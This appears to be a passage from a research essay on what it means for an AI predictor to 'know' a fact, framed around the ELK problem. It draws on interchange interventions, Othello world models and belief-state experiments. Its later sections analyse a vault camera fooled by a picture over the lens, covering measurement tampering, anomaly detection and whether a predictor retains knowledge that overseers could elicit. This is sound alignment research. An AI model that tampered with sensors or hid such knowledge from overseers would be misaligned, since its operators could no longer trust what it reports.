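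Shanahan is right that knowing the forecast is different from knowing the fact. But the nursery rhyme is a special case, because no fact behind it could help with the forecast, and the model can only memorise the words. Facts about geography do help with forecasts. A model that had memorised only the sentence about Rwanda would do poorly on "Heading south from Kigali, they crossed the border into", whereas a model that internally tracked where countries are would do well on both sentences and on thousands of others.

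Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein make the general form of this reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Tracking the truth may be a means to a system's goal even if it is not the goal itself. People are partly products of a process that maximises genetic fitness, yet they track the truth in some domains some of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein offer this only as a "live hypothesis", and it is weaker for text than for footage. Much of what people write is false, so a model that has to continue a flat-earther's blog needs to track what flat-earthers believe. A camera records what is in front of it, although that may be a screen showing something false.

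*Are language models rational?* (2024) accepts that language models represent things and asks whether those representations are beliefs. Imagining is also a form of representation, but only belief has truth as its standard of correctness. The same distinction applies to pure predictors. A single run of FGN may show a hurricane hitting Jamaica, but that run is closer to an imagined storm than to a belief. The share of runs in which the hurricane hits is a better candidate for a belief. Even a false model can predict accurately, as when astronomers predicted the planets' positions fairly well from a false account of their orbits. A definition of knowledge that uses accuracy as the goal must therefore separately require that the predictor tracks something real.

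More recent work has turned from whether language models could have beliefs to whether attributing beliefs to them is useful. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie, which requires some idea of what they believe. It acknowledges that whether models have beliefs is still disputed, but cites evidence of internal "world models", such as the representation of the board in Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in Othello. It also reports that larger models' stated beliefs pass consistency checks more often. This is weak evidence about latent knowledge, because a human simulator would give consistent answers too.

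Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test attributions of belief more strictly. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions. For many of the decisions, the instructions specified what counted as a good choice. A model might have to act whenever the probability was above one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or consider a bet at 2:1 odds. A rational decision-maker would make the same choices under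 all three of these instructions.

Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. They then used that number to predict the model's other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve them. For the most capable models, the method also worked on types of instruction and domains not used to fit it.

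The experiment supports one step in the argument for counting accuracy as a goal. Interpretationists normally have to infer beliefs and desires together, which is why the guard with the newspaper is so hard to interpret. Smolin and Wilder stated the payoffs, which largely settled what to assume about desires, much as a fixed loss does for a predictor. A single degree of belief then explained most of what the strongest models did.

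It doesn't refute Shanahan, since the models tested follow instructions and are not bare next-word predictors. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degrees of belief shift as it reasons through a case, so it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs in one conversation from those of the underlying model. Nobody could run their test on a pure predictor, which takes no instructions and makes only one kind of decision. To find out whether a pure predictor knew about the screen, we would have to look inside it for something that tracks the screen and see whether removing that made its forecasts worse.

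## Knowledge as whatever lowers the predictor's error

Instead of defining knowledge, Christiano and colleagues list seven informal signs of it in an appendix to their report. A method for training reporters clearly fails if the reporter gives an answer when all seven signs suggest that the model knew another was better.

Four of the signs rule out misunderstanding as the reason for a wrong answer. The question must be about something definite in the outside world, such as where the diamond is, and the two answers must be very different. The thing asked about must have effects that people can observe and roughly understand. The model must also understand people's language well enough to answer correctly when people could work out the answer themselves.

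The other three signs concern what the model has worked out:

- The fact matters to the loss. The best output depends on it, and if the fact had been different, the losses of the possible outputs would have been very different too.
- Some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact, and this correlation causes the model's loss to be lower.
- On the input in question, the model's output has a much lower loss than it would have had if the fact had been otherwise, and the same feature is the reason.

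The first of these conditions is not enough alone, because a tunnel under the vault affects the loss even if the predictor has missed it. The second requires the predictor to have detected the tunnel, and the third excludes a feature that usually works but failed this time. Christiano and colleagues regard the seven signs together as strong evidence of knowledge. They do not claim that all knowledge must show them, and they allow that a case might show all seven without seeming like knowledge.

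In a 2022 reply to Demski, Christiano gave a shorter version, in which a model knows the value of X when it is "behaving differently based on the value of X" to get a lower loss. He said this definition was not yet well defined, and that this was the main way ELK was not well defined. His version doesn't require the model to know that it knows. Demski had described someone who believes water is made of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with chemistry. Under Christiano's version, this person could know the chemistry.

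Christiano's wording suggests a purpose, but a pure predictor needn't have one if accuracy is only the standard for judging it. The loss-based definition therefore makes a claim about causes. A predictor knows a fact, over a given range of inputs, when:

1. the fact makes a difference to what the sensors will record;
2. some feature of the predictor varies with the fact; and
3. the predictor's forecasts depend on that feature and have a lower loss because it varies with the fact.

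### Replacing a feature's value

The third condition suggests an experiment. If a feature lowers the loss because it varies with the fact, then giving it the value that belongs to a different state of the fact should raise the loss:

1. Run the predictor on an input and record the loss.
2. Run it on another input, where the fact is different, and record the feature's value.
3. Run it on the first input again, but overwrite the feature with the recorded value and let the rest of the computation continue.
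4. Score the new forecast against what the sensors really recorded on the first input, and note the rise in loss.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, including pairs where the fact is the same.

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has a feature that registers whether the back door is bolted. The camera will show a diamond in the morning with a probability of 0.9 if the door is bolted and 0.2 if it isn't, and the predictor forecasts exactly these odds. (The numbers are invented.)

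| Back door | Average loss with the feature's own value | Average loss with the value from a night when the door was the other way | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolted | 0.47 bits | 2.12 bits | 1.65 bits |
| Unbolted | 0.72 bits | 2.69 bits | 1.97 bits |

If the value comes from another night when the door was the same, the forecast doesn't change, so the loss doesn't rise. This comparison is needed because overwriting part of a network can damage it. Damage would raise the loss whether or not the door differed between the two nights, whereas removing knowledge about the door should raise it only when the door differed.

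Researchers call this kind of replacement an interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of explaining how language models work, defines it as fixing a variable at the value it would have had on a different input. The older method is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the fact from the network's internal state. A probe can show that a feature varies with a fact, but *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that it can't show what the feature does.

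### A network that tracks a board it has never seen

In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, then flips the trapped discs. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs on the board, which a list of past moves doesn't state. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, without the board or the rules, and the network's only task was to predict the next move.

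After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. Another version was trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's internal state. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of the squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified roughly 26%. They then chose a square and adjusted the network's internal state until the probe's output for that square changed. To score the network's predictions, they took as many of its top predictions as the edited board had legal moves, then counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 cases, the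 edited network averaged 0.12 errors, and the unedited network, scored against the same edited boards, averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that legal play could never produce, so the network can't have memorized its legal moves in training. The averages in those cases were 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

This differs slightly from the replacement procedure, because Li and colleagues did not copy a value from another game, and they counted errors against the edited board instead of measuring the loss on the real one. But their edit would almost certainly raise the loss on the real game. If it cut the probability of a move from 0.1 to 0.001 and the player then made that move, the loss on that move would rise from 3.3 bits to 10.

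*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) identified the feature more precisely. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and simple additions to its internal state are then enough to control its moves. To answer whether a disc was black, a direct translator would have to combine this feature with whose turn it was.

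Later experiments suggest that the finding extends beyond one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on the game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and games with altered rules. Edits based on a probe for one game worked nearly as well on the other game's boards. Some lists of moves are legal in two of these games but lead to a different board in each. The best forecast is then a weighted mixture of the moves that each board allows. Because no single board is correct in these cases, the network can know at most how likely each board is.

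### Belief states

This kind of uncertainty is normal for a predictor that watches a vault through a camera. Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied it in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), using hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The network receives only the symbols. The best possible forecaster keeps a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

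One of their examples is a sequence that repeats 0, 1, and then a random bit. Someone who starts watching partway through and sees 0 and then 1 can be sure the random bit comes next. Someone who sees 1 and then 0 can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of the pattern. Both observers should give even odds for the next bit, but they should disagree about the one after it. The first can be certain it will be 0, while the second should give 0 a probability of only one quarter.

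Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states, called Mess3. The possible belief states for this process form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional internal state space where the network's states, projected onto it, formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

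For another process, many different belief states imply the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol forecasts much less closely (0.31). The network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next forecast, presumably because they would matter to later ones. These results show that features vary with the belief state, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts depended on those features.

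Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran that test on the same Mess3 network. Ordinary regression recovered the belief state almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.00009. But changing the network's belief along the directions it found hardly moved the forecasts. The mean squared error between the new forecasts and those implied by the new belief was 0.214. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, recovered the belief state about 40 times less accurately, but changing the belief along its directions reduced the forecast error to 0.002.

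They explain the difference with a formula for the weight that the regression gives to each independent direction in the network's internal state:

weight = covariance with the belief state / (variance + penalty)

Ordinary regression has no penalty, so when the internal state barely varies along some direction, it divides by a number close to zero, and a slight correlation can produce a very large weight. One such direction had more than 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight, although the network barely used it. The penalty keeps the divisor from getting so small. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by which value made the interventions work best, so accuracy at reading the belief state would not have led them to the right feature. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) likewise uses separate scores for whether a belief can be read from a network and whether the output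 responds to it.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, came closer to the full procedure. Their transformer predicted the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other, and it kept its beliefs about each agent in a separate part of its internal state. When they took a belief about one agent from another sequence and inserted it, the forecast moved about 98% of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives for that belief. Such edits did not work well for some of the other processes they tried.

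Similar results hold for language models that were never trained on these processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a different belief moved the forecasts toward that belief and away from the original, but inserting a random belief did not move them toward the same target.

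These experiments compared forecasts with what the inserted belief implied, and did not report a rise in loss. But whenever the wrong belief and the correct one imply different forecasts, a forecast that follows the wrong belief differs from the true odds. That forecast must then have a higher average loss, because logarithmic loss is strictly proper.

A replacement that has no effect is weaker evidence. When Balcells and colleagues edited early layers, later layers often restored the old forecast. Li and colleagues also found that the network partly undid their edits, so they repeated the edit at each later layer. A network might also keep two copies of a fact, so replacing one could leave the loss unchanged. To show that the predictor doesn't use a fact, an experimenter has to replace every feature that tracks it and prevent the network from repairing the change.

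### The relocation test with a coin

The replacement procedure changes the predictor and keeps the world fixed, while Flint's relocation test does the opposite. Both give the same number for a simple coin predictor.

Suppose the predictor uses Laplace's rule, which sets the probability of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. Its first forecast is 0.5, so it loses 1 bit on the first flip of any coin. After 89 heads in 98 flips, its forecast is 90/100. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the predictor's expected loss on the next flip is 0.47 bits.

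Now someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 10% of the time. The predictor's average loss on the next flip is

0.1 × 0.152 + 0.9 × 3.322 ≈ 3.00 bits.

A predictor that had seen only the second coin, with 9 heads in 98 flips, would forecast 0.1 and lose 0.47 bits per flip. The relocated predictor does about 2.5 bits worse, and by Flint's test this shortfall measures what it had learned about the first coin. The shortfall shrinks if the predictor keeps counting. After 98 more flips with 10 heads, it forecasts about 0.5 and loses about 1 bit per flip, as it did at the beginning.

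To apply the replacement procedure, we leave the first coin in place and change the count of heads from 89 to 9. The forecast falls to 0.1 and the average loss rises to 3.00 bits, again an increase of about 2.5 bits.

The relocation test misses anything built into the predictor from the start. Suppose a second predictor has no counter, and its maker has fixed its forecast at 0.9. It loses 0.47 bits on the first coin and 3.00 on the second. An identical predictor that has been predicting the second coin all along also loses 3.00 bits on it, so the shortfall is zero. By this test, the second predictor knows nothing about the first coin, even though it forecasts that coin as well as the predictor that learned.

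This may be acceptable for Flint's purposes, since *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* belongs to a series on how knowledge accumulates. It is awkward for a trained network, because the result depends on when we start measuring. If we start before training, the test can measure everything the network learns, but if we start afterwards, whatever training put into its parameters, such as how doors swing and how light falls on a diamond, counts as built in.

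The replacement procedure has a similar limitation if values can come only from other inputs, because the forecast is 0.9 on every input, so the replacement changes nothing. We would have to take the value from a predictor made for a different coin. Changing 0.9 to 0.1 would then raise the loss by 2.5 bits, showing that the predictor uses the number. Whether the number tracks the coin depends on how the maker chose it. If she flipped the coin many times before choosing 0.9, she would have chosen a different number for a different coin, but if she guessed, the number is right by luck.

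This complicates the case of the exact copy of a predictor created by a freak accident. The copy's features still vary with the facts that differ from one input to the next, so it knows those facts as well as the original does. But its fixed parameters match the world by accident, so it is less clear that the copy knows the facts they reflect.

### One input or many

Suppose the back door is bolted and the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to the camera showing a diamond in the morning. A thief comes through the roof, the camera shows an empty pedestal, and the loss is 3.32 bits. If we had replaced the door feature with its value from an unbolted night, the forecast would have been 0.2 and the loss only 0.32 bits. On this night, correctly registering that the door was bolted increased the predictor's loss by 3 bits.

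A single outcome is therefore a poor test of knowledge, even about a single night. We need the predictor's average error over what could have happened that night. Experimenters can calculate this average for a hidden Markov model because they know the true odds. For a real vault, they would have to estimate it from similar nights, so their judgment of what the predictor knows about one input would depend partly on other inputs.

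The opposite problem arises if the power fails and the camera will show only darkness. The feature still indicates that the door is bolted, but changing the feature doesn't affect the forecast. If knowledge requires use on this input, the predictor doesn't know tonight that the door is bolted, but it does if the feature only has to help prediction in general.

The looser requirement suits a reporter better, because the owner wants to hear about the door on dark nights too. But a feature that generally lowers the loss may still be wrong on a particular night, for example if the bolt has snapped and the feature hasn't changed. The looser version must therefore also require the feature's value to be correct on this input. Christiano and colleagues list both general use and use on this input, so they avoid the choice but cover only cases where the two agree. The choice matters more when a sensor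 has been tampered with, because a feature that usually lowers the loss may then have a different effect.

### Which inputs to average over

The average rise in loss depends on how often the fact matters. Replacing the door feature raises the loss by about 1.8 bits if bolted and unbolted nights are equally common. If the back door affected the footage on only one night in a thousand, the average rise over all nights would be less than 0.002 bits, and an experimenter could easily miss it. Measuring the rise only on nights when the door matters avoids this, but someone has to know which nights those are.

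The range of inputs also affects which fact the feature tracks. Suppose a red lamp comes on whenever someone bolts the door. If the lamp works throughout training, a feature that detects the lamp tracks the bolt perfectly, but it stops tracking the bolt if the lamp later fails. Whether the predictor knew about the bolt therefore depends on whether we include nights with a broken lamp among the inputs. Demski similarly warns in *ELK Thought Dump* that a high correlation between a fact and the reporter's answer during training may not last once the system is in use.

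Pairing inputs too freely can cause a different error. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an intervention can mislead if it sets the internal state to a value that never occurs naturally, because this can activate pathways the network never otherwise uses. The loss might then rise even though the feature normally does nothing. They reduce this risk by requesting only possible belief states from the Mess3 network and, in a second experiment on a language model, by copying values the model produced for another person's name. Li and colleagues' success with impossible boards suggests that unusual values don't always make an intervention misleading.

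The relevant range for ELK includes the situations where the owner will rely on the reporter, some of which will be unlike anything in training. People may not know the fact in those situations, and if they don't, they can't check directly that the feature varies with it. The definition can still be correct about what the predictor knows there, but applying it requires evidence that the feature behaves as it did in the cases people could check.

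### If the fact had been otherwise

Demski's example shows why the wording of this condition matters. A predictor has seen someone push the first domino in a chain and knows that nothing will interfere, so it knows that the last domino will fall. Nozick's definition requires that if the last domino were not going to fall, the predictor would not expect it to. One way to test this is to imagine intervening to hold up the last domino. The predictor would still expect it to fall, because its information about the first domino would be the same. By this test, the predictor would not count as knowing that the last domino will fall, although it plainly does.

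Demski prefers to read the condition in terms of conditional probability. We look at the cases where the last domino stays up and ask what the predictor expects in them, instead of changing the last domino. Suppose there are 1,000 chains, someone pushes the first domino in 500 of them, and hidden glue holds up the last domino in 5 of those 500. The last domino stays up in 505 cases, including 500 where nobody pushed anything and the predictor correctly expects no fall. The predictor is right in 99% of the cases where the last domino stays up, so its expectation tracks the fact very well.

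The conditional reading suits the requirement that a feature vary with the fact across inputs, but not Christiano and colleagues' condition about the input in question. That condition compares the loss of the same output in the real world and in a world where the fact is different. The predictor meets it, because the forecast of a fall would have had a high loss if hidden glue had held up the last domino. On the conditional reading, the predictor might not meet it, because in most cases where the last domino stays up, nobody pushed the first one, and the predictor would have forecast this correctly with an equally low loss.

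The definition therefore needs both readings, each in a different place. The replacement procedure is a causal intervention, but it changes a feature inside the predictor, not the dominoes, so Demski's objection doesn't apply.

Conditional probability alone would credit the predictor with too much knowledge. Suppose the last domino always wakes a neighbour when it falls, and the neighbour is never on camera. A feature that tracks the fall then also tracks whether the neighbour wakes, and it lowers the loss. The requirement that the fact make a difference to the sensors excludes the neighbour's waking if we read "make a difference" causally, because giving him earplugs would change whether he woke but not what the camera recorded.

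### The diamond or the pixels

No such requirement separates the diamond from the pixels that show it. As long as the camera works normally and the lights are on, a feature that tracks one also tracks the other. Both affect the loss, and replacing the feature has the same effect whether we say it represents the diamond or the pixels. By the loss-based definition, the predictor knows about both.

One way to separate a feature that tracks the diamond from one that tracks only the current pixels is to turn off the lights. The pixels are then dark whether or not the diamond is there, so only the feature that tracks the diamond has different values in the two cases. That difference is useful because the lights will come back on. If the diamond is still there, a predictor that kept track of it might give its reappearance a probability of 0.99 and lose 0.01 bits, while one that had lost track and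 gave even odds would lose a full bit.

Shai and colleagues separate two candidates in the same way by comparing belief states with next-symbol forecasts, but this works only for some processes. For Mess3, the belief state and the next-symbol forecast determine each other exactly, and Balcells and colleagues point out that no linear probe can show which one a network represents. They found information beyond the next-symbol forecast for other processes, but they leave open whether it affects predictions of later symbols.

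Even a feature that tracks the diamond in the dark might represent future pixels rather than the diamond itself. Similarly, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how models extrapolate from a small amount of new data and finds that Othello models tend to rely on the set of legal next moves rather than the board. They may then treat two boards alike if both allow the same moves, even though the discs are different.

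The possibility of error also helps distinguish the candidates. Both *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) require that a representation carry information about something, that the system use this information, and that the representation be capable of being wrong. Suppose a feature outputs "yes" when the camera will show a diamond but the pedestal is empty. This output is wrong if the feature represents the diamond, but right if it represents the pixels. Low loss supports the pixel interpretation here, because "yes" leads to a good forecast.

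The case for saying that a feature is about the diamond is stronger if the predictor has to forecast several sensors. Suppose the vault also has a second camera and a scale under the pedestal. If replacing one feature makes both cameras' forecasts show an empty pedestal and lowers the forecast weight by the weight of the diamond, it is hard to say that the feature is about only one camera's pixels. The diamond is the common cause of all three readings, and the feature plays the same role in the forecasts. We could still describe the feature as a summary of everything the sensors will record, and on inputs where all the sensors work normally, the loss would give no evidence against this description.

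## What the predictor knows when a sensor has been tampered with

Tampering can make the camera's image of the diamond differ from what is actually there, which doesn't happen in normal footage. The argument that a predictor must know about the tampering rests on its correctly predicting what the camera will show.

Christiano and colleagues make this argument more precise for a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. If it expects the camera to show a diamond because a robber will interfere with the camera, some of the probabilities it computes must reflect that interference. They use the same idea to judge whether a reporter has failed. They think a model most likely knows its answer is wrong when it denies that an event happened but correctly predicts the event's observable consequences.

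They extend this from the tampering to the diamond. They say that a predictor that expects the camera to show a diamond because a convincing fake will replace the real one very likely understands that the real one is not in the room. But knowing that someone has interfered with the camera is different from knowing that the diamond is gone, and the two don't contribute equally to a good forecast.

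### A false picture over the lens

Suppose that on one night in five, someone covers the camera's lens with a picture of the diamond on its pedestal. On those nights the diamond itself is there only one time in ten, because people who cover the lens usually mean to steal it. On other nights it is there nine times in ten. In the morning, the camera shows a diamond if the picture covers the lens or the diamond is on the pedestal. (This example does not come from Christiano and colleagues, and its numbers are invented.)

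Let T stand for "a false picture covers the lens" and D for "the diamond is there".

| T | D | Probability | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.02 | A diamond |
| True | False | 0.18 | A diamond |
| False | True | 0.72 | A diamond |
| False | False | 0.08 | An empty pedestal |

The camera shows a diamond on 92% of nights. A predictor that knows neither fact does best to forecast 0.92 every night, and its average loss is

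−0.92 log₂ 0.92 − 0.08 log₂ 0.08 ≈ 0.402 bits.

A predictor that knows only T loses nothing on the tampered nights, when the camera is certain to show a diamond. On the other nights it forecasts 0.9 and loses 0.469 bits on average, so its average loss over all nights is 0.8 × 0.469, or about 0.375 bits. We can calculate the loss for a predictor that knows only D in the same way.

| What the predictor knows | Average loss |
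|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.402 bits |
| Only T | 0.375 bits |
| Only D | 0.232 bits |
| Both | 0 |

Learning about the tampering saves only 0.027 bits for a predictor that knows nothing else, since the camera would probably have shown a diamond anyway. It saves 0.232 bits for a predictor that already knows where the diamond is, because when the diamond is gone, what the camera shows depends on the picture.

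A single correct forecast is therefore poor evidence of knowledge. On a tampered night, the predictor that knows nothing gives a probability of 0.92 to what the camera shows and loses only 0.12 bits. Correct forecasts are good evidence of knowledge only if the predictor also does well on nights when the camera shows an empty pedestal. The evidence is stronger when the false picture is more detailed. If a thief played a film of a guard walking past at a particular moment, a predictor could hardly forecast the guard without tracking the film.

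The argument is much weaker for the diamond. Knowing D lowers the loss by 0.469 bits when there is no tampering, but by nothing when there is, because the camera then shows a diamond either way. If knowledge has to lower the loss on the night in question, the predictor knows where the diamond is only on nights without tampering, when the owner can already tell from the camera.

### Changing one fact at a time

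Suppose the picture covers the lens one night and the diamond is gone. Suppose also that the predictor has a separate feature for each fact, that both features are correct, and that it never gives any outcome a probability above 0.99. The replacement procedure can change either feature or both.

| Features changed | What the features now indicate | Forecast probability of a diamond on camera | Loss |
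|---|---|---|---|
| None | Picture up, diamond gone | 0.99 | 0.01 bits |
| D alone | Picture up, diamond there | 0.99 | 0.01 bits |
| T alone | No picture, diamond gone | 0.01 | 6.64 bits |
| Both | No picture, diamond there | 0.99 | 0.01 bits |

Changing T alone ruins the forecast, so the predictor is using the fact that the picture is up. But if we copied both T and D from a typical night without a picture, both would change and the forecast would still be right, because the diamond is there on such a night. (The diamond is missing on one untampered night in ten, and copying from one of those nights would ruin the forecast.) So when we compare with a typical night, the predictor counts as knowing that someone tampered with the camera only if we hold D fixed.

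"If nobody had tampered with the camera" could mean that the thief never came, in which case the diamond would probably still be there. It could also mean that someone took the picture down after the theft, in which case the camera would show an empty pedestal. The loss-based definition depends on whether a particular feature affects the forecast, and the direct way to find out is to change that feature and hold everything else fixed.

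No such choice helps with the diamond, because the forecast stays right whether we change D alone or change T along with it. So on this night the predictor doesn't know that the diamond is gone, even though one of its features correctly represents that it is. Christiano and colleagues' informal signs don't settle the matter either, because one of them requires the model's output to be better than it would have been if the fact had been different.

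### Other nights and later checks

The feature for D makes no difference tonight, but it is useful on other nights. It is also correct tonight, so under the looser definition the predictor does know that the diamond is gone.

This answer assumes that the feature keeps working when a picture covers the lens, but the loss doesn't depend on whether it does. One predictor might work out both facts every night. Another might check the lens first and, if it finds a picture there, leave the feature for D set to "there" without looking further. Both would have a loss of zero. The looser definition treats both correctly, since the second predictor's feature is wrong on the night of the theft and that predictor doesn't know the diamond is gone. But the definition doesn't determine which of the two training will produce. A network that runs the same computation on every input saves no time by skipping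 a step, so training may do little to favor the exception, but this is a guess about networks and doesn't follow from their accuracy.

A later check would make it useful for the predictor to track whether the diamond is still there. Suppose that after each tampered night there is a 5% chance of an audit, in which a guard removes the picture and the camera records the pedestal. Knowing D on a tampered night then reduces the expected loss by 0.05 × 0.469, or about 0.023 bits. Changing D alone now raises the expected loss by about 0.33 bits, because the predictor would be confidently wrong if an audit took place. By the strict version of the definition, the predictor now knows that the diamond is gone.

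Averaged over all nights, however, tracking the diamond behind the picture saves less than 0.005 bits, while tracking it on untampered nights saves 0.375, 80 times as much. Training might never produce a feature that saves so little. The search makes this worse because it favours plans whose footage looks good to the end, and so tends to pick the ones that no audit will expose. Adding uninstalled sensors to the definition wouldn't strengthen the training either.

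Perhaps the owner doesn't need to know about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues say it would be enough for people to be able to ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room. The reporter could even attribute the footage to chance, as long as it didn't claim that the camera was showing the room as usual. In the example, an owner who rejected every plan that covers the lens would occasionally reject one that keeps the diamond safe, but that seems a minor loss. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, likewise note that either a detector for the diamond or a detector for tampering would remove the incentive to tamper.

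They also describe a weakness in detecting tampering by looking for signs that someone attempted it. If outsiders may be attacking the sensors too, such signs appear both when a thief has fooled the camera and when the vault has stopped him from fooling it. An owner who rejected every plan with these signs would also reject the plans that defend the camera.

### A single variable for the footage

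So far the predictor has had separate features for T and D. It could instead have a single feature for "the camera will show a diamond", which would be enough to bring the loss to zero. There would then be no other feature to replace, and the predictor would know what the camera was going to show without knowing why.

Such a predictor could memorise the outcomes of a few plans, but a thousand possible actions at each of ten steps make 10³⁰ plans, far too many to memorise. It therefore has to work out what a new plan will do. The natural way is to work out what will be in front of the lens and, if nothing is, what will be on the pedestal. T then appears at an intermediate step, even if the predictor's last step keeps only the prediction about the footage.

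The definition should therefore count features at every step of the computation, and a reporter that reads only the last step could miss what the predictor knew. This restores much of the argument from correct forecasts, but not all of it, because the predictor might have found a shortcut, such as the rule that the footage never changes again once a ladder appears in front of the camera. It would then be tracking ladders, which are evidence of pictures only as long as thieves need ladders to reach the lens.

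*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes a strategy based on the steps of the predictor's computation. The strategy is to use inputs without sensor tampering to find the normal reason the forecasts show a diamond, then test whether that reason still applies on each new input.

In the example, the normal reason for forecasting a diamond is that the diamond is there. On an untampered night, changing D from "there" to "gone" changes the forecast from a diamond to an empty pedestal. On a tampered night, changing D does nothing. Earlier, this result counted against the claim that the predictor knows about the diamond, but here it serves as a warning that the camera no longer depends on the diamond. The test works even on the predictor that stops tracking the diamond once it detects a picture over the lens. The test doesn't show whether the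 diamond is gone, but it requires the predictor to have a feature for the diamond only on ordinary nights, when people can check the answer.

Roger and colleagues explain a similar idea with an imaginary assistant called Rob the Robot, who understands only how the predictor works on ordinary inputs. Rob examines the computation behind its forecast for one sensor and has to guess its forecasts for the others. If the diamond is really there, he recognises the step that works out that the diamond is present, and he expects the other forecasts to agree. If someone has tampered with the first sensor, he finds an unfamiliar computation and can't guess the other forecasts. Roger and colleagues warn that this works only if the predictor has one shared step for working out the diamond's presence and uses it for both ordinary and unfamiliar plans.

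### Tampering that no observation will reveal

Reading the intermediate steps works only while those steps still exist. A predictor that watches a vault for weeks can't keep all the footage, so it has to keep a summary. If the false picture stays up permanently and nobody ever checks behind it, the predictions may stay accurate even if the summary omits that someone put the picture there.

Computational mechanics, a theory of how much of its past a process has to store to produce its future, makes this exact. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, start with all the possible histories, where a history is everything observed so far. They put two histories in the same group if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other, and they call these groups causal states. They then prove three things:

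1. The causal state predicts the future as well as the whole history does. This follows from the grouping, because all the histories in a group give the same odds.
2. No equally accurate summary takes less memory. A summary that lumped together histories from two causal states would have to average two different sets of odds, which would leave it more uncertain about the future. An equally accurate summary can therefore only divide the causal states further, and extra divisions never reduce the memory it needs.
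3. Any summary that is equally accurate and takes equally little memory is the same grouping, apart from histories that have zero probability.

*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) still presents this grouping as the exact solution to the problem of finding the smallest optimal predictor.

Suppose the early footage reveals both T and D, and the camera's view never changes after that. Three of the four cases in the example then have the same future, in which the camera always shows a diamond. The smallest optimal predictor merges them and remembers only whether the camera will show a diamond or an empty pedestal. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure memory by the average uncertainty about which state the predictor is in, which here is 0.402 bits. Remembering both T and D would take 1.191 bits and wouldn't improve the forecasts. The predictor may have watched the thief cover the lens, but once the picture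 is in place, it keeps nothing that distinguishes this case from one in which no thief came.

No reporter can recover information that such a predictor has discarded. At best, a direct translator could give the probability that the diamond is gone on a night when the camera shows one, which is 0.18/0.92, or about 20%. Anyone who saw only the diamond footage and knew how often people cover lenses would give the same figure, so the direct translator and the human simulator agree here.

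Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed rewarding reporters for giving different answers about two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a hacked camera hides its theft. The Center objected that a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick some world that fits the footage. If the predictor has merged the two worlds, the idea fails for a simpler reason, because even an honest reporter has no information to tell them apart.

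The theorem also shows that any chance of an audit, however small, prevents a merger. A missing diamond behind the picture then has a different future from a diamond still in place, so an ideal predictor has to distinguish the two. Shalizi and Crutchfield add that this holds only if the predictor has to forecast the whole future. If it forecasts only the next minute, it can discard anything that an audit tomorrow would reveal.

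Real networks don't have to behave like this. The theorem assumes that the predictor knows the exact probabilities, that they don't change over time, and that it uses only the process's own past. The SmartVault's predictor, however, learns from limited data and also receives possible actions. An optimal predictor also doesn't have to be minimal, since a network can keep distinctions it doesn't need and still forecast perfectly. So the theorem shows only that a network wouldn't need to remember the tampering to predict perfectly, not that a trained network will forget it.

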